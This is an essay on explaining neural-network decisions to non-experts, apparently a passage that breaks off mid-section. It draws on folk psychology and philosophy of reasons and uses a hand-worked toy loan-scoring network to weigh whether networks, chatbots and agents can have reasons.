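# Explaining neural network decisions to non-experts: do we have the words?

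## What is a reason, and what does a neural network compute?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many steps of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the general structure of the arithmetic, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs are close to the correct ones on a large set of examples. Neural networks score loan applications, label photographs and write text. When one contributes to a decision about someone, that person may well ask why the decision was made. The program's owner can print out all of the arithmetic, but that is not what people usually mean by a reason.

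Researchers call work on this problem explainable AI. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he complained that most of his colleagues had skipped that literature and relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is. So it makes sense to begin with how people explain things.

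### How people explain what people do

The psychologist Bertram Malle has given the most developed account of everyday explanation. In *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) writes that people judge whether a behaviour was intentional before they explain it. They count an action as intentional when the agent wanted some outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to perform the action, had the skill for it, and was aware of carrying out the intention while acting. Belief, desire, intention and reason are folk concepts, which are the everyday concepts people use to explain behaviour.

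If people judge that a behaviour was unintentional, they give a cause explanation, in which they identify what brought the behaviour about without claiming that anyone acted on it as a reason. Malle's example is "She was nervous because she really wanted to win the game." The sentence mentions a desire, but the woman did not decide to be nervous as a way of winning. In another of his examples, a woman bought milk because she wanted to make a cake. The grammar is the same, but this sentence gives a reason, since she bought the milk in light of what she wanted. The word "wanted" therefore does not settle whether a sentence gives a reason or a cause, including when somebody says that a program "wanted" something.

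People explain intentional actions in three ways. By far the most common is the reason explanation, which cites the beliefs, desires or values in light of which the agent chose the action. For example, one student told the researchers that she had chosen to major in psychology because she wanted to go to graduate school in counselling psychology and thought the major was the right background for it. This desire and belief together make her choice sensible.

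People can also cite what lies behind an agent's reasons, which Malle calls the causal history of reasons. "Anne invited Ben for dinner because she is friendly" explains an intentional act by a trait that lies behind whatever reasons Anne had. She did not think to herself that she was friendly and should therefore invite Ben. Character traits make up only about a fifth of such explanations; the rest cite things like childhood, culture, bodily states or some cue in the situation. Finally, people sometimes take the agent's reasons for granted and explain how the action succeeded. For example, they might say that a basketball player hit her free throws because she had practised all week. Malle calls the practice an enabling factor.

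Reasons can be distinguished from the other two by testing whether the item could have been a premise in the agent's own thinking. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, ask why Jessie punished her son. One answer is that she thought he broke the window, and another is that she is a tyrant. Jessie could have reasoned from the broken window to the punishment, but she would hardly have reasoned from her own tyranny, even if it did lead her to punish him. Malle breaks this into two requirements, subjectivity and rationality. Subjectivity requires the reason to be the agent's own view of things, right or wrong, so "she thought she was late for her class" explains why a woman rushed off even if she had plenty of time. Rationality requires the agent's beliefs and desires to fit together in a way that makes the action look reasonable.

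According to Malle, about 80% of the explanations people give for intentional behaviour are reasons. In an earlier study of his, which covered 20 behaviours, how intentional a behaviour was rated predicted whether people explained it by reasons or causes (a correlation of at least 0.90). That is a small sample, but correlations in psychology are rarely stronger. Rejecting a loan application is clearly intentional, at least when a person does it, so an applicant will expect reasons by default.

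The choice between the modes can also affect blame. Malle notes that a racquetball player who hits an opponent tends to say "I didn't see you", which presents the blow as having a cause but no reason, and so reduces the blame. A bank clerk who says that the computer came up with a low number is arguably deflecting blame in the same way, whether or not he means to.

Malle studies the concepts people use to explain behaviour, and none of this shows that beliefs and desires actually drive it. Folk psychology, as Miller puts it, "describes how we think we think", and an explanation that cites a person's reasons can be wrong about that person, too.

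### Reasons that favour, reasons that motivate, reasons that explain

Philosophers classify reasons by the question they answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of it, so that fact is a normative reason. If the minister introduces the tax because of that fact, it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That would be her motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of the tax.

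Explanatory reasons can differ from both normative and motivating reasons. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so there is no infidelity to count in favour of anything he does. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing.

A loan officer's refusal can have all three kinds of reason. Suppose the applicant will not be able to repay (normative), the officer noticed two missed payments and refused her because of them (motivating), and he noticed them only because a new manager had told everyone to look harder (explanatory). An applicant who asks for "the reason" might mean any of the three. The word doesn't make clear which, because it also covers plain causes. *Stage Setting*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, lists ordinary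 uses of this kind, such as a person being late because of traffic and a woman not getting a job because the hiring committee was biased. The committee members need not have thought of their bias as grounds for anything.

Malle, a psychologist, treats reasons as mental states, so the student's reason is her wanting and her thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is now a minority view among philosophers. Othello shows the problem with it, because when he deliberates he considers what Desdemona has done, not what he believes. On the majority view, the reason is the consideration itself (or the supposed fact), and the agent has access to it through belief. Both sides agree that a reason explanation has to describe how things looked to the agent, which is the part that matters here.

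Miller reports a related distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and their roundness serves no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody needed them to roll. A question about a program's output could be of either type, and an answer to one will not satisfy someone asking the other.

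### Why this rather than that

Miller regards it as the most important finding for anyone who builds explanations into software that people ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind, which philosophers call the foil. Suppose someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" and is told that she was hot. This is a fine answer if they wondered why she didn't leave it closed, but useless if they wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain doing that equally well.

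People usually leave the foil unspoken, and a disappointed applicant could have several in mind. She may want to know why the bank turned her down rather than offering her a smaller sum, why it accepted her neighbour but not her, or why it turned her down this year after accepting her last year. Each question has a different answer, but each answer can be short. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. Pointing to the six legs is enough to explain why it labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, without mentioning the eyes or wings. A full explanation of why the picture counts as a beetle would have to cover all its features.

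Miller cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that not all why-questions are contrastive. In their view, people sometimes want the whole causal story, typically out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. Loan refusals are mostly unexpected, so the disagreement probably makes little difference to explaining credit decisions.

Miller finds that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are content with one or two causes selected from a very large number. A reason explanation therefore consists of a few considerations, as the agent saw them, that address the contrast the listener has in mind.

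### A network small enough to work by hand

The bank, the applicant and every number in the following example are invented, and the neural network is far smaller than anything a bank would use.

The bank describes each applicant by three inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: income (x1), debt (x2) and years at the current address (x3). The network passes these to two hidden units. A hidden unit is a small calculation between input and output, and "hidden" means only that its result appears in neither. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, which are fixed numbers that set how much an input counts and in which direction. It adds up the products, adds a constant if it has one, and replaces the total by zero if it is negative. A last step combines the two units into a score:

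- h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)
- score = h1 − 0.5·h2

The bank grants credit at a score of 0.5 or more. Without the cut-off at zero, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the three inputs, and the hidden units would add nothing.

An applicant comes along with an income of 0.5, a debt of 0.6 and 0.8 for years at her address:

- h1 = max(0, 2·0.5 − 0.6) = 0.4
- h2 = max(0, 0.6 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4
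- score = 0.4 − 0.5·0.4 = 0.2

The score falls short of 0.5, and the bank refuses.

The hidden unit h1 grows with income and shrinks with debt. "What she can afford" is a passable description of it, although people don't double their income before subtracting their debt. The unit h2 is stranger, as a few values show.

| Debt (x2) | Years at address (x3) | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
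| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The unit h2 comes on only when debt and long residence occur together. Even the largest possible value of one has no effect if the other is zero. When the unit is on, a rise in one makes up for an equal fall in the other. No everyday word describes this combination. A made-up phrase such as "long-settled debtor" suggests a type of person, but h2 gives the same value to someone with heavy debt and a medium-length stay as to our applicant, who has moderate debt and a long stay.

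A human concept is a way that people group or judge things. A machine concept is one that a network uses in its computation, whether or not people use it too. In this toy case, h1 is close to a human concept and h2 is not.

Nothing in the arithmetic is marked as a reason, either. It consists of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. Debt enters both hidden units, but it is never labelled as a ground for refusal. The words "income" and "debt" come from the bank's description of its columns, and the score would still be 0.2 without them.

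Unlike the credit network, some programs contain a list of goals that can be used in explanations. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, used Malle's account of reasons to build a system for the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes to storage spots. The system infers which spot the player is heading for and explains its guess by citing the move that most strongly supports it. Its explanations matched people's own in over 73% of scenarios. But the program starts with a list of candidate goals, and the behaviour it explains is that of a player who is trying to reach one.

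### Where the weights come from, and how many there are

In a real network, training sets the weights, which in the example are 2, −1 and −0.5. Suppose the bank has a file on a past applicant with the same three inputs, whom a human assessor scored 0.5. The network's score of 0.2 is off by 0.3, which gives a squared error of 0.09. Changing the last weight from −0.5 to −0.4 raises the score to 0.24 and reduces the squared error to about 0.068. Changing it to −0.6 instead increases the error to about 0.116. So training moves that weight up a little. It also moves every other weight in the direction that reduces the error, using calculus to find all the directions at once. It then repeats this with the next file, and goes through all the files many times.

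Training would keep a unit like h2 because it lowered the error on old files. The old assessors may have been harder on people with debts who had stayed put for years, or the pattern may be an accident of who applied. The final weights are the same in both cases. Training is a bit like the causal history that Malle describes for Anne and her dinner invitation, since both are background that explains how things came to be this way. But Anne's friendliness is the causal history *of her reasons*, and it is not obvious that a network has any reasons that its training could explain.

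In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a larger network, also invented. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a system called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, which is too low. Her data consists of about 100,000 whole numbers, including her number of Twitter followers. The network has 10 layers of 128 units each, and every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, which makes about 150,000 connections. That total leaves out the connections from the data to the first layer, which would add another 12.8 million if each of the 100,000 numbers went to each of the 128 units. Real networks can be much bigger. OpenAI reported that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which is roughly a million times the 150,000 connections in SmartCredit.

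When a network has two hidden units, a person can look at each one and try to describe it. Lucie tries this with SmartCredit. She points to a unit in the middle of the network, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number means about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole assesses her. She then asks whether the decision was due to her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these appears in the input, but it can't tell her how the network weighs them except by pointing again to millions of operations, more than anyone could keep track of.

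The bank in this story could perhaps be more helpful, since methods exist for dividing a score among the inputs, or for finding a change in the inputs that would reverse a decision. But the network's size is only part of Lucie's difficulty. The three-input network is small enough for anybody to check every step, but h2 still has no name.

### Faithful and plausible

Any explanation the bank gives its applicant can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. It is faithful if it matches what the network computed, and plausible if it sounds right to its audience.

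The bank could tell the applicant who scored 0.2 that she has not lived at her address for long enough. This would be false, because at her level of debt each additional year *lowers* the network's score, but it sounds plausible because it is easy to imagine lenders preferring people who stay put. The bank could instead tell her that her score was h1 minus half of h2, and give her the formulas. That would be completely faithful to the network, but most applicants would not regard it as an answer. Or the bank could say that her debt is high for her income. Many people would expect this explanation, and it accurately describes h1, but it leaves out h2, which cut her score from 0.4 to 0.2.

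Listeners are not well placed to notice the difference. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) summarize research showing that people judge explanations more by their usefulness and relevance than by how likely the cited cause is to be true. People also too often prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one. These studies concern everyday causal explanations, not neural networks, but listeners seem unlikely to be stricter about a system they cannot inspect.

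Miller points out that if an explainer wants to win somebody's trust, a convincing explanation that is less likely to be true could work better than the true cause. He also distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows that a decision was good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. A bank could justify refusing our applicant by citing her debts, and quite possibly be right about the risk, without describing the network at all. In the philosophers' terms, it would have given a normative reason to somebody who may have been asking for a motivating one.

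A human loan officer's explanation is correct if it names what he took into account. In the network, h2 came to 0.4 and lowered the score by 0.2. Could the bank's statement that the applicant's debt and long residence were "the reason" be true in the way that the broken window was Jessie's reason for punishing her son, or only in the way that traffic is the reason somebody is late?

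## Can a neural network have reasons?

Whether a program can have reasons depends on what it takes to have beliefs and desires, and philosophers have never agreed about that, even for people. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the current dispute over language models to these older disagreements about language and cognition. Applying each position to the same three systems makes comparison easier.

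The first example is the invented credit network from the previous section, which has two hidden units and gave our applicant a score of 0.2 when she needed 0.5. The second is a chatbot, which holds conversations using a language model (a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text). The third is an agent, which uses a language model to pursue a task over many steps. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an agent whose files record its observations, beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. The agent's program feeds these sentences to the language model, which writes a plan, and the agent acts on it.

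Suppose a bank uses an agent of this kind to decide on loans. Its file of desires contains the sentence "Keep defaults below 3 per cent." After processing an application, it adds "This applicant missed two payments in March" to its beliefs and writes a plan to refuse her.

### Belief and desire as tools of prediction

Daniel Dennett pointed out that people can predict what a thing will do in several ways. They can work from its physics or from what it was designed to do. They can also take what he called the intentional stance, the subject of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), by working out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, if this reliably predicts a system's behaviour, then the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question of whether it *really* has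 them. One of his examples is a chess programmer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The program's code contained no such rule, but the remark was useful to anyone playing against it.

Donald Davidson held a similar view, and philosophers call both versions interpretationism. Davidson's interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the most sense of what a creature does and says. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this interpreter can use only behaviour as evidence, and that such programmes have gradually fallen out of favour. David Lewis proposed a more permissive version in 1974. He asked how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl if we knew every physical fact about him, including what happens in his brain.

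Interpretationism is of little help with the credit network. Two more invented applicants have the same income and debt but have lived at their addresses for different lengths of time.

| | Income | Debt | Years at address | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | Granted |
| Long-term resident | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Refused |

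Someone who treats the network as a prudent lender that wants its money back and believes settled people are safer would not expect this result. They could correct the prediction by adding a belief that people with debts are worse risks the longer they have stayed put. But this belief only restates h2 in words. They would have to read the formula to find it, and could then use the formula instead. Dennett allowed that people could take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. But a thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold, whereas the credit network does nothing differently if its borrowers default.

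In practice, nobody can predict a chatbot's answers by doing the arithmetic. But someone who assumes that it knows French geography and wants to be helpful will correctly predict much of what it prints. This method works less well when the answer changes with the wording of the question. Chalmers thinks a chatbot has no stable belief in those cases, and he compares them to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief either way. The loan agent is probably the easiest of the three to interpret. Anyone who knows its recorded desire can guess that it will try a second credit bureau if the first one doesn't respond.

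An interpretationist could therefore tell an applicant that the agent refused her because it believed she had missed two payments. This is true as long as the belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts what the agent does. But several interpretations might predict it equally well. Suppose "it wants to avoid defaults" and "it wants to copy the old assessors" lead to the same predictions on every file anyone has tried. We couldn't tell from its behaviour which was right, but the applicant would consider them very different reasons.

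### What gives an output its meaning

Cappelen and Dever, who told the story of Lucie and SmartCredit in the previous section, start from a different requirement: "Without content, there are no reasons." Something has content if it is about something. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is about a tower and a city, and it can be true or false, whereas a sock is not about anything. If Lucie asks for a justification, the number 550 has to amount to a claim, such as that she is a high risk, or there is nothing to justify. Whatever justifies that claim needs content too.

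According to Cappelen and Dever, a network's content can't be found in its arithmetic, just as examining a dollar bill under a microscope won't show what makes it valuable. The bill's value depends on how people use it. They borrow much of this position, called externalism, from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that a name refers to someone because a chain of speakers leads back to an occasion when somebody gave that person the name. A speaker can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, so nothing in the speaker's head determines whom the name refers to.

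SmartCredit had no naming ceremony and has no intention of using words as others do. Cappelen and Dever therefore want to remove the human parts of Kripke's theory and look for equivalents in the network's history. Their example is SkinVision, a program that assesses moles. A programmer could make it print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead of a malignancy estimate, but it would still be a medical program rather than a legal one because of how it was trained. Similarly, our applicant's score of 0.2 can mean that she is a poor credit risk because training pushed the network towards the scores of human credit assessors and the bank uses its output as a credit score.

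Externalism also fits chatbots fairly well. When a chatbot writes "debt", the word can mean debt because the chatbot learned from people who used it that way. The sentences in the loan agent's files can have meaning for the same reason.

However, the meaning of a score is not a reason for it. Cappelen and Dever admit that they haven't given Lucie a way of getting a justification from SmartCredit, and they leave the content of its internal states for later work. It seems doubtful that external facts alone could provide one. A second credit network could learn from the same files and serve the same bank, but compute its score as h1 minus 0.2 and ignore years at the address. It would also give our applicant 0.2. On the externalist account, both scores mean the same thing, but her long residence counted against her in only one of the networks. To find out which, somebody has to look inside them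 or at least try them on altered inputs. Cappelen and Dever mention in a footnote that two networks trained on the same data can end up detecting different properties.

One argument for ignoring a network's internal mechanism is that people explained their decisions for thousands of years without knowing how brains work. This is a good reason to think that an explanation need not describe the mechanism behind a decision, but whether the explanation is true may still depend on that mechanism.

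The book's imaginary engineer, Alfred, would rather do without content. Cappelen and Dever construct an alternative for him, in which the bank should treat a score as evidence, like a reading from a reliable instrument. The reading would then be the bank's reason for refusing Lucie, and the network would have no reason. They reply that it is hard to know whether the instrument is reliable. A few bits of coloured tape can cause a stop sign detector to fail, which suggests that the network was detecting some other property that happened to coincide with stop signs in the training photographs. The unit h2 could also be detecting a property that coincides with the intended one only in the training data.

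### From answers to reasons

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much stronger view. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and plans of its own. They begin with what they regard as a plain observation: if someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add a series of links:

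- Anything that reliably answers questions correctly knows things, and anything that knows things has beliefs.
- Answering is a kind of action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to achieve its goals can reason.

In their account, actions are things done for reasons, and reasons are considerations that one can state in favour of one's actions. So if a chatbot acts, it has reasons. They think each link in this argument is a reasonable inference unless there is strong evidence against it, rather than true by definition, and that none of the links depends on how the network works inside.

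Cappelen and Dever's argument depends mostly on the first observation, and they spend a lot of time on people who reject it. They complain that many sceptics move from "it completes text" to "it *just* completes text" without any argument. A van Gogh is pigment in oil, but nobody concludes that it is just that. They also argue that mistakes don't show that a system lacks a mind, since children make things up and give irrelevant answers all the time. They answer these bad arguments well, but that doesn't establish that a chatbot understands anything.

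*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever on one point, that traditional philosophy builds in assumptions about human beings. But it also accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a habit of treating them as human. If so, a judgment like "it understood my question" comes partly from the observer's habits, so it is a poor starting point for the rest of the argument.

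The argument doesn't apply to the credit network that turned our applicant down, since that network can't answer questions or correct its mistakes. This leaves it without any reasons. Even for a chatbot, the argument shows at most that it has *some* reasons. Someone denied a loan by a chatbot wants to know which reason was behind that particular answer, and she can't learn that from a general argument about minds.

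Cappelen and Dever describe the last chapter of their book as speculative, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest. They suggest there that familiar AI systems probably have "nothing like desires, and states only analogically like beliefs". They also take seriously the possibility that these systems use contents no human can express, and point out that most work on explainable AI assumes the opposite. The unit h2 is a mild example of such content, since anyone can read its formula.

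### Attitudes to propositions

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks people will need something like beliefs and desires to understand AI systems, but he wants to find them partly by examining the computation. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are relations to a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, such as that it is hot outside, and it can be true or false. A person can believe a proposition, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

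Much of the research on the insides of networks is a search for concepts, and Chalmers argues that finding them isn't enough. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because it matters which attitude the system has to it. In his lending example, a system might believe that members of some demographic group are often denied loans, or it might have this as a goal, and the difference would matter to an applicant from that group.

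Chalmers's main proposal is thought logging, which means building a system that records another system's propositional attitudes over time. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts that move as a goal and makes it. A more ambitious version, reason logging, would also record which earlier attitudes led to which later ones. He expects reason logging to be especially helpful to ordinary people.

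To fill in such a log, someone needs a theory of what the states inside a system represent. Chalmers finds two main ideas in the existing theories. Theories based on information hold that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, while theories based on use hold that it represents whatever the behaviour it produces is directed at. He thinks a complete theory will probably need both ideas.

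Both ideas apply to h2, which carries information about the combination of debt and long residence, and which the network uses as a mark against the applicant. A log of our applicant's case could therefore have an entry for h2, although no short phrase would express it, and Chalmers allows that some entries may need new notation. The links would also need to show how much each state mattered. Without h2, our applicant would have scored 0.4 and still been refused, but the long-term resident in the table would have scored 0.5 and got the loan. A log that only linked h2 to both refusals would mislead our applicant.

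Chalmers introduces *generalized* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind, to avoid the common objection that a network with two hidden units doesn't believe anything. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. He makes a similar move in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), where a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has real beliefs. These definitions make it much easier for a sentence like "the system refused you because it represented you as a risk" to be true. But the sentence then means less than an applicant is likely to think, because the system has a reason only in the sense that a thermostat has a reason for turning on the heating.

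Chalmers lists a number of obstacles to thought logging:

- A system may have infinitely many attitudes. For example, anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on for every other alternative. A log would have to pick out the important ones.
- Nobody has a complete theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.
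- If externalists are right, the system's internal states don't fix what it believes, and the log also needs facts about its surroundings.
- Most existing methods test for one proposition at a time, and researchers have to choose the proposition beforehand.
- These methods mostly detect states that resemble beliefs, and it isn't clear how to extend them to goals.

The state that researchers find may also be less like a belief than it seems. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called ...", the model did not supply the Eiffel Tower. A person who thought the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could easily complete that sentence.

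In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon point out that people treat beliefs as separate items, each of which may or may not have contributed to a given action. Someone might have two good reasons for going to the office but go because of only one. In many neural networks, the same weights store everything the network has learned and contribute to every output. Ramsey, Stich and Garon conclude that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition was responsible for an output. If they are right, reason logging will fail for such networks because there would be no fact to record. Chalmers replies that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, and that humans may be an example. His reply defends attitudes in general, but it is less clear that it defends the claim that a particular attitude produced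 a particular refusal.

The case for having reasons is stronger for the loan agent, because its files are already a rough thought log. The language model wrote its plan to refuse from text that included the sentence about the missed payments. That sentence comes closer than anything in the credit network to passing the previous section's test for a reason, which was whether the item could have been a premise in the agent's own thinking. However, the model may have ignored the sentence and responded to something else, such as the applicant's postcode. Someone at the bank could check by deleting the sentence and running the agent again. The way the network inside the agent weighs the sentences against one another is no more visible than the inside of SmartCredit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers how memory, tools and the ability to act might affect what one can say about a language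 model's mind, and reports that there is currently little evidence on the question.

### The objection that these words mislead

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that people mislead themselves when they apply words like "believes" and "knows" to language models. Suppose someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon and it prints "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the user has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the text the model learned from. He accepts "believes" and "knows" as everyday shorthand, as when a driver says the satnav thinks the car is in a field. But he worries that language models are so fluent that people take the shorthand literally. In his view, believing something in the full sense requires being able to check it against the world and change one's mind, while a bare language model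 can only continue text.

*AI and World Models* (2026) is blunter and denies that language models have any beliefs. It attributes the impression that they do to instinct, and notes that companies selling language models have no commercial interest in correcting it. Chatbots also produce phrases like "I believe" and "I understand" without being asked to, which encourages users to think of them as people.

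Cappelen and Dever could call the blunt version an example of the "just an X" fallacy. Shanahan's version is harder to dismiss because he names a specific ability that belief requires and a bare language model lacks. For the same reason, his argument is weaker against agents. The loan agent can request a new credit report, find that the missed payments were a clerical error, and replace the sentence in its file. The agent is then doing more than continuing a text, though whether it has changed its mind is debatable.

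*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critique of arguments meant to debunk minds in language models, notes that commentators usually argue about particular capacities and seldom accept or reject every mental word at once. That approach seems right for credit decisions, too. An applicant needs to know whether her address counted against her, not whether the system is conscious, and a sceptic can tell her that without any mental words. The sceptic would say that the *bank* refused her because its program gave her 0.2, and that her debt lowered the score in two places. This combines a cause explanation of the score with a reason explanation of what the bank did. It avoids the phrase "the system decided", and on Shanahan's view it loses nothing by doing so.

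### Do people explain themselves any better?

So far, the comparison has been with a human loan officer who knows his reasons and reports them. Psychologists have given grounds for doubting that many people can do this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer would, by picking a reason that seems likely. In the vocabulary of the previous section, the shoppers' explanations were plausible but not faithful.

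In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues use evidence of this kind to argue that critics of AI hold it to a double standard. Human decision-makers are opaque too, yet people accept a judge's explanation in terms of beliefs and aims without asking how the judge's brain works. According to Kasirzadeh's summary of their position in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021), explanations of opaque systems should also come from Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, the bank may tell our applicant that the system refused her because it judged her debt to be high for her income, and it doesn't have to explain h1 and h2.

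The double-standard argument is persuasive against regulators who want a network's full workings, but less so as a defence of any particular explanation. The stockings experiment shows that people sometimes give false reasons without noticing, and it would be strange to let banks do the same on that basis. Kasirzadeh imagines Nora, a job applicant rejected by an algorithm, who wants a true explanation rather than a just-so story that arranges events into a sensible whole.

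Uwe Peters makes a different reply in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022). He grants that people's reports of their reasons may be inaccurate when they make them, but argues that giving a reason often changes what a person does afterwards. Suppose a loan officer says that he refused someone for missing two payments. If he approves a similar applicant the next day, his colleagues can ask him to explain the difference, and he probably wants to think of himself as consistent. So he tends to act in ways that fit the reason he gave, and it becomes a better guide to his decisions. Systems that generate explanations for AI don't regulate themselves like this, and Peters warns that people may wrongly assume that they do.

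Suppose the bank tells the long-term resident in the table that the system refused him because his debt was high for his income. The newcomer has the same debt and income, and she got the loan. A human officer who had given this reason would be under some pressure to treat the two alike. The network applies its formula consistently, but the explanation has no effect on the formula, so later decisions can keep contradicting the explanation.

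Peters says that people frequently regulate themselves by the reasons they give, and the size of the advantage depends on how frequently they do. An officer who handles hundreds of files and never meets an applicant twice may feel very little pressure to do so. A machine might also be able to regulate itself this way. The loan agent could record the reason it gave in its own file and process that record before the next application. A bank could hold itself to the explanations it sends out by checking later decisions against them and retraining the network when they conflict. The bank, rather than the network, would then be regulating itself, and it could reasonably offer the applicant a reason in its own name.

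In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that somebody should be morally responsible for decisions that rely on AI, and that this often requires a human to make the final choice. That human can't be properly responsible without an explanation of the system's recommendation. They think reason explanations suit this purpose best, and they are particularly interested in cases where the human and the system disagree.

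The long-term resident would be such a case. A reviewer at the bank might think he looks creditworthy and wonder why he scored only 0.3. If she learns that he lost 0.2 for having both debts and a long stay at his address, she can ask whether this is a good ground for refusing anyone. She will probably decide it isn't and approve the loan. If she upholds the refusal on that ground, it becomes her reason, whether or not it was ever the network's. But she can adopt it as a reason only if someone has first described h2 to her in terms she can assess.

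## Do neural networks compute with concepts that people have words for?

Describing h2 to the reviewer at the bank is fairly easy because it has a short formula. In a network with millions of units, researchers first have to find out what each unit responds to, and then whether people have a word for it.

The computer scientist Been Kim pictures the problem as two overlapping circles, one for the concepts people have and one for the concepts a machine has. In a talk summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she gave an example from outside the human circle. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a 37th move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that commentators found very strange and that turned the course of the game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call the circles H and M in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and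 transfer in AlphaZero*. Shared concepts are in M∩H, concepts only people have are in H−M, and concepts only machines have are in M−H.

The credit network provides an example for each region. The unit h1 is close to "what she can afford", so it belongs roughly in M∩H, and h2 belongs in M−H. The concept "has lived at the same address for a long time" belongs in H−M. The network receives the time at the address as an input, but its hidden units keep only part of that information. If an applicant has no debt, h2 is zero however long she has lived there, so the hidden units can't distinguish someone who moved in last week from someone who has been there for twenty years.

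In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts that people and neural networks seem to share will turn out to differ on close inspection. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, whose activity rose and fell with how positive a text was. Hewitt and his co-authors would rather call its concept sentiment-M, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

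### Reading a known concept from a network's activity

A probe tests whether a network's activity contains information about a concept people already have. Researchers collect inputs with and without the concept, pass them through the network without changing it, and record the activity of one layer, the list of numbers its units produce. They look for a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts whether the concept is present, and test it on inputs they held back.

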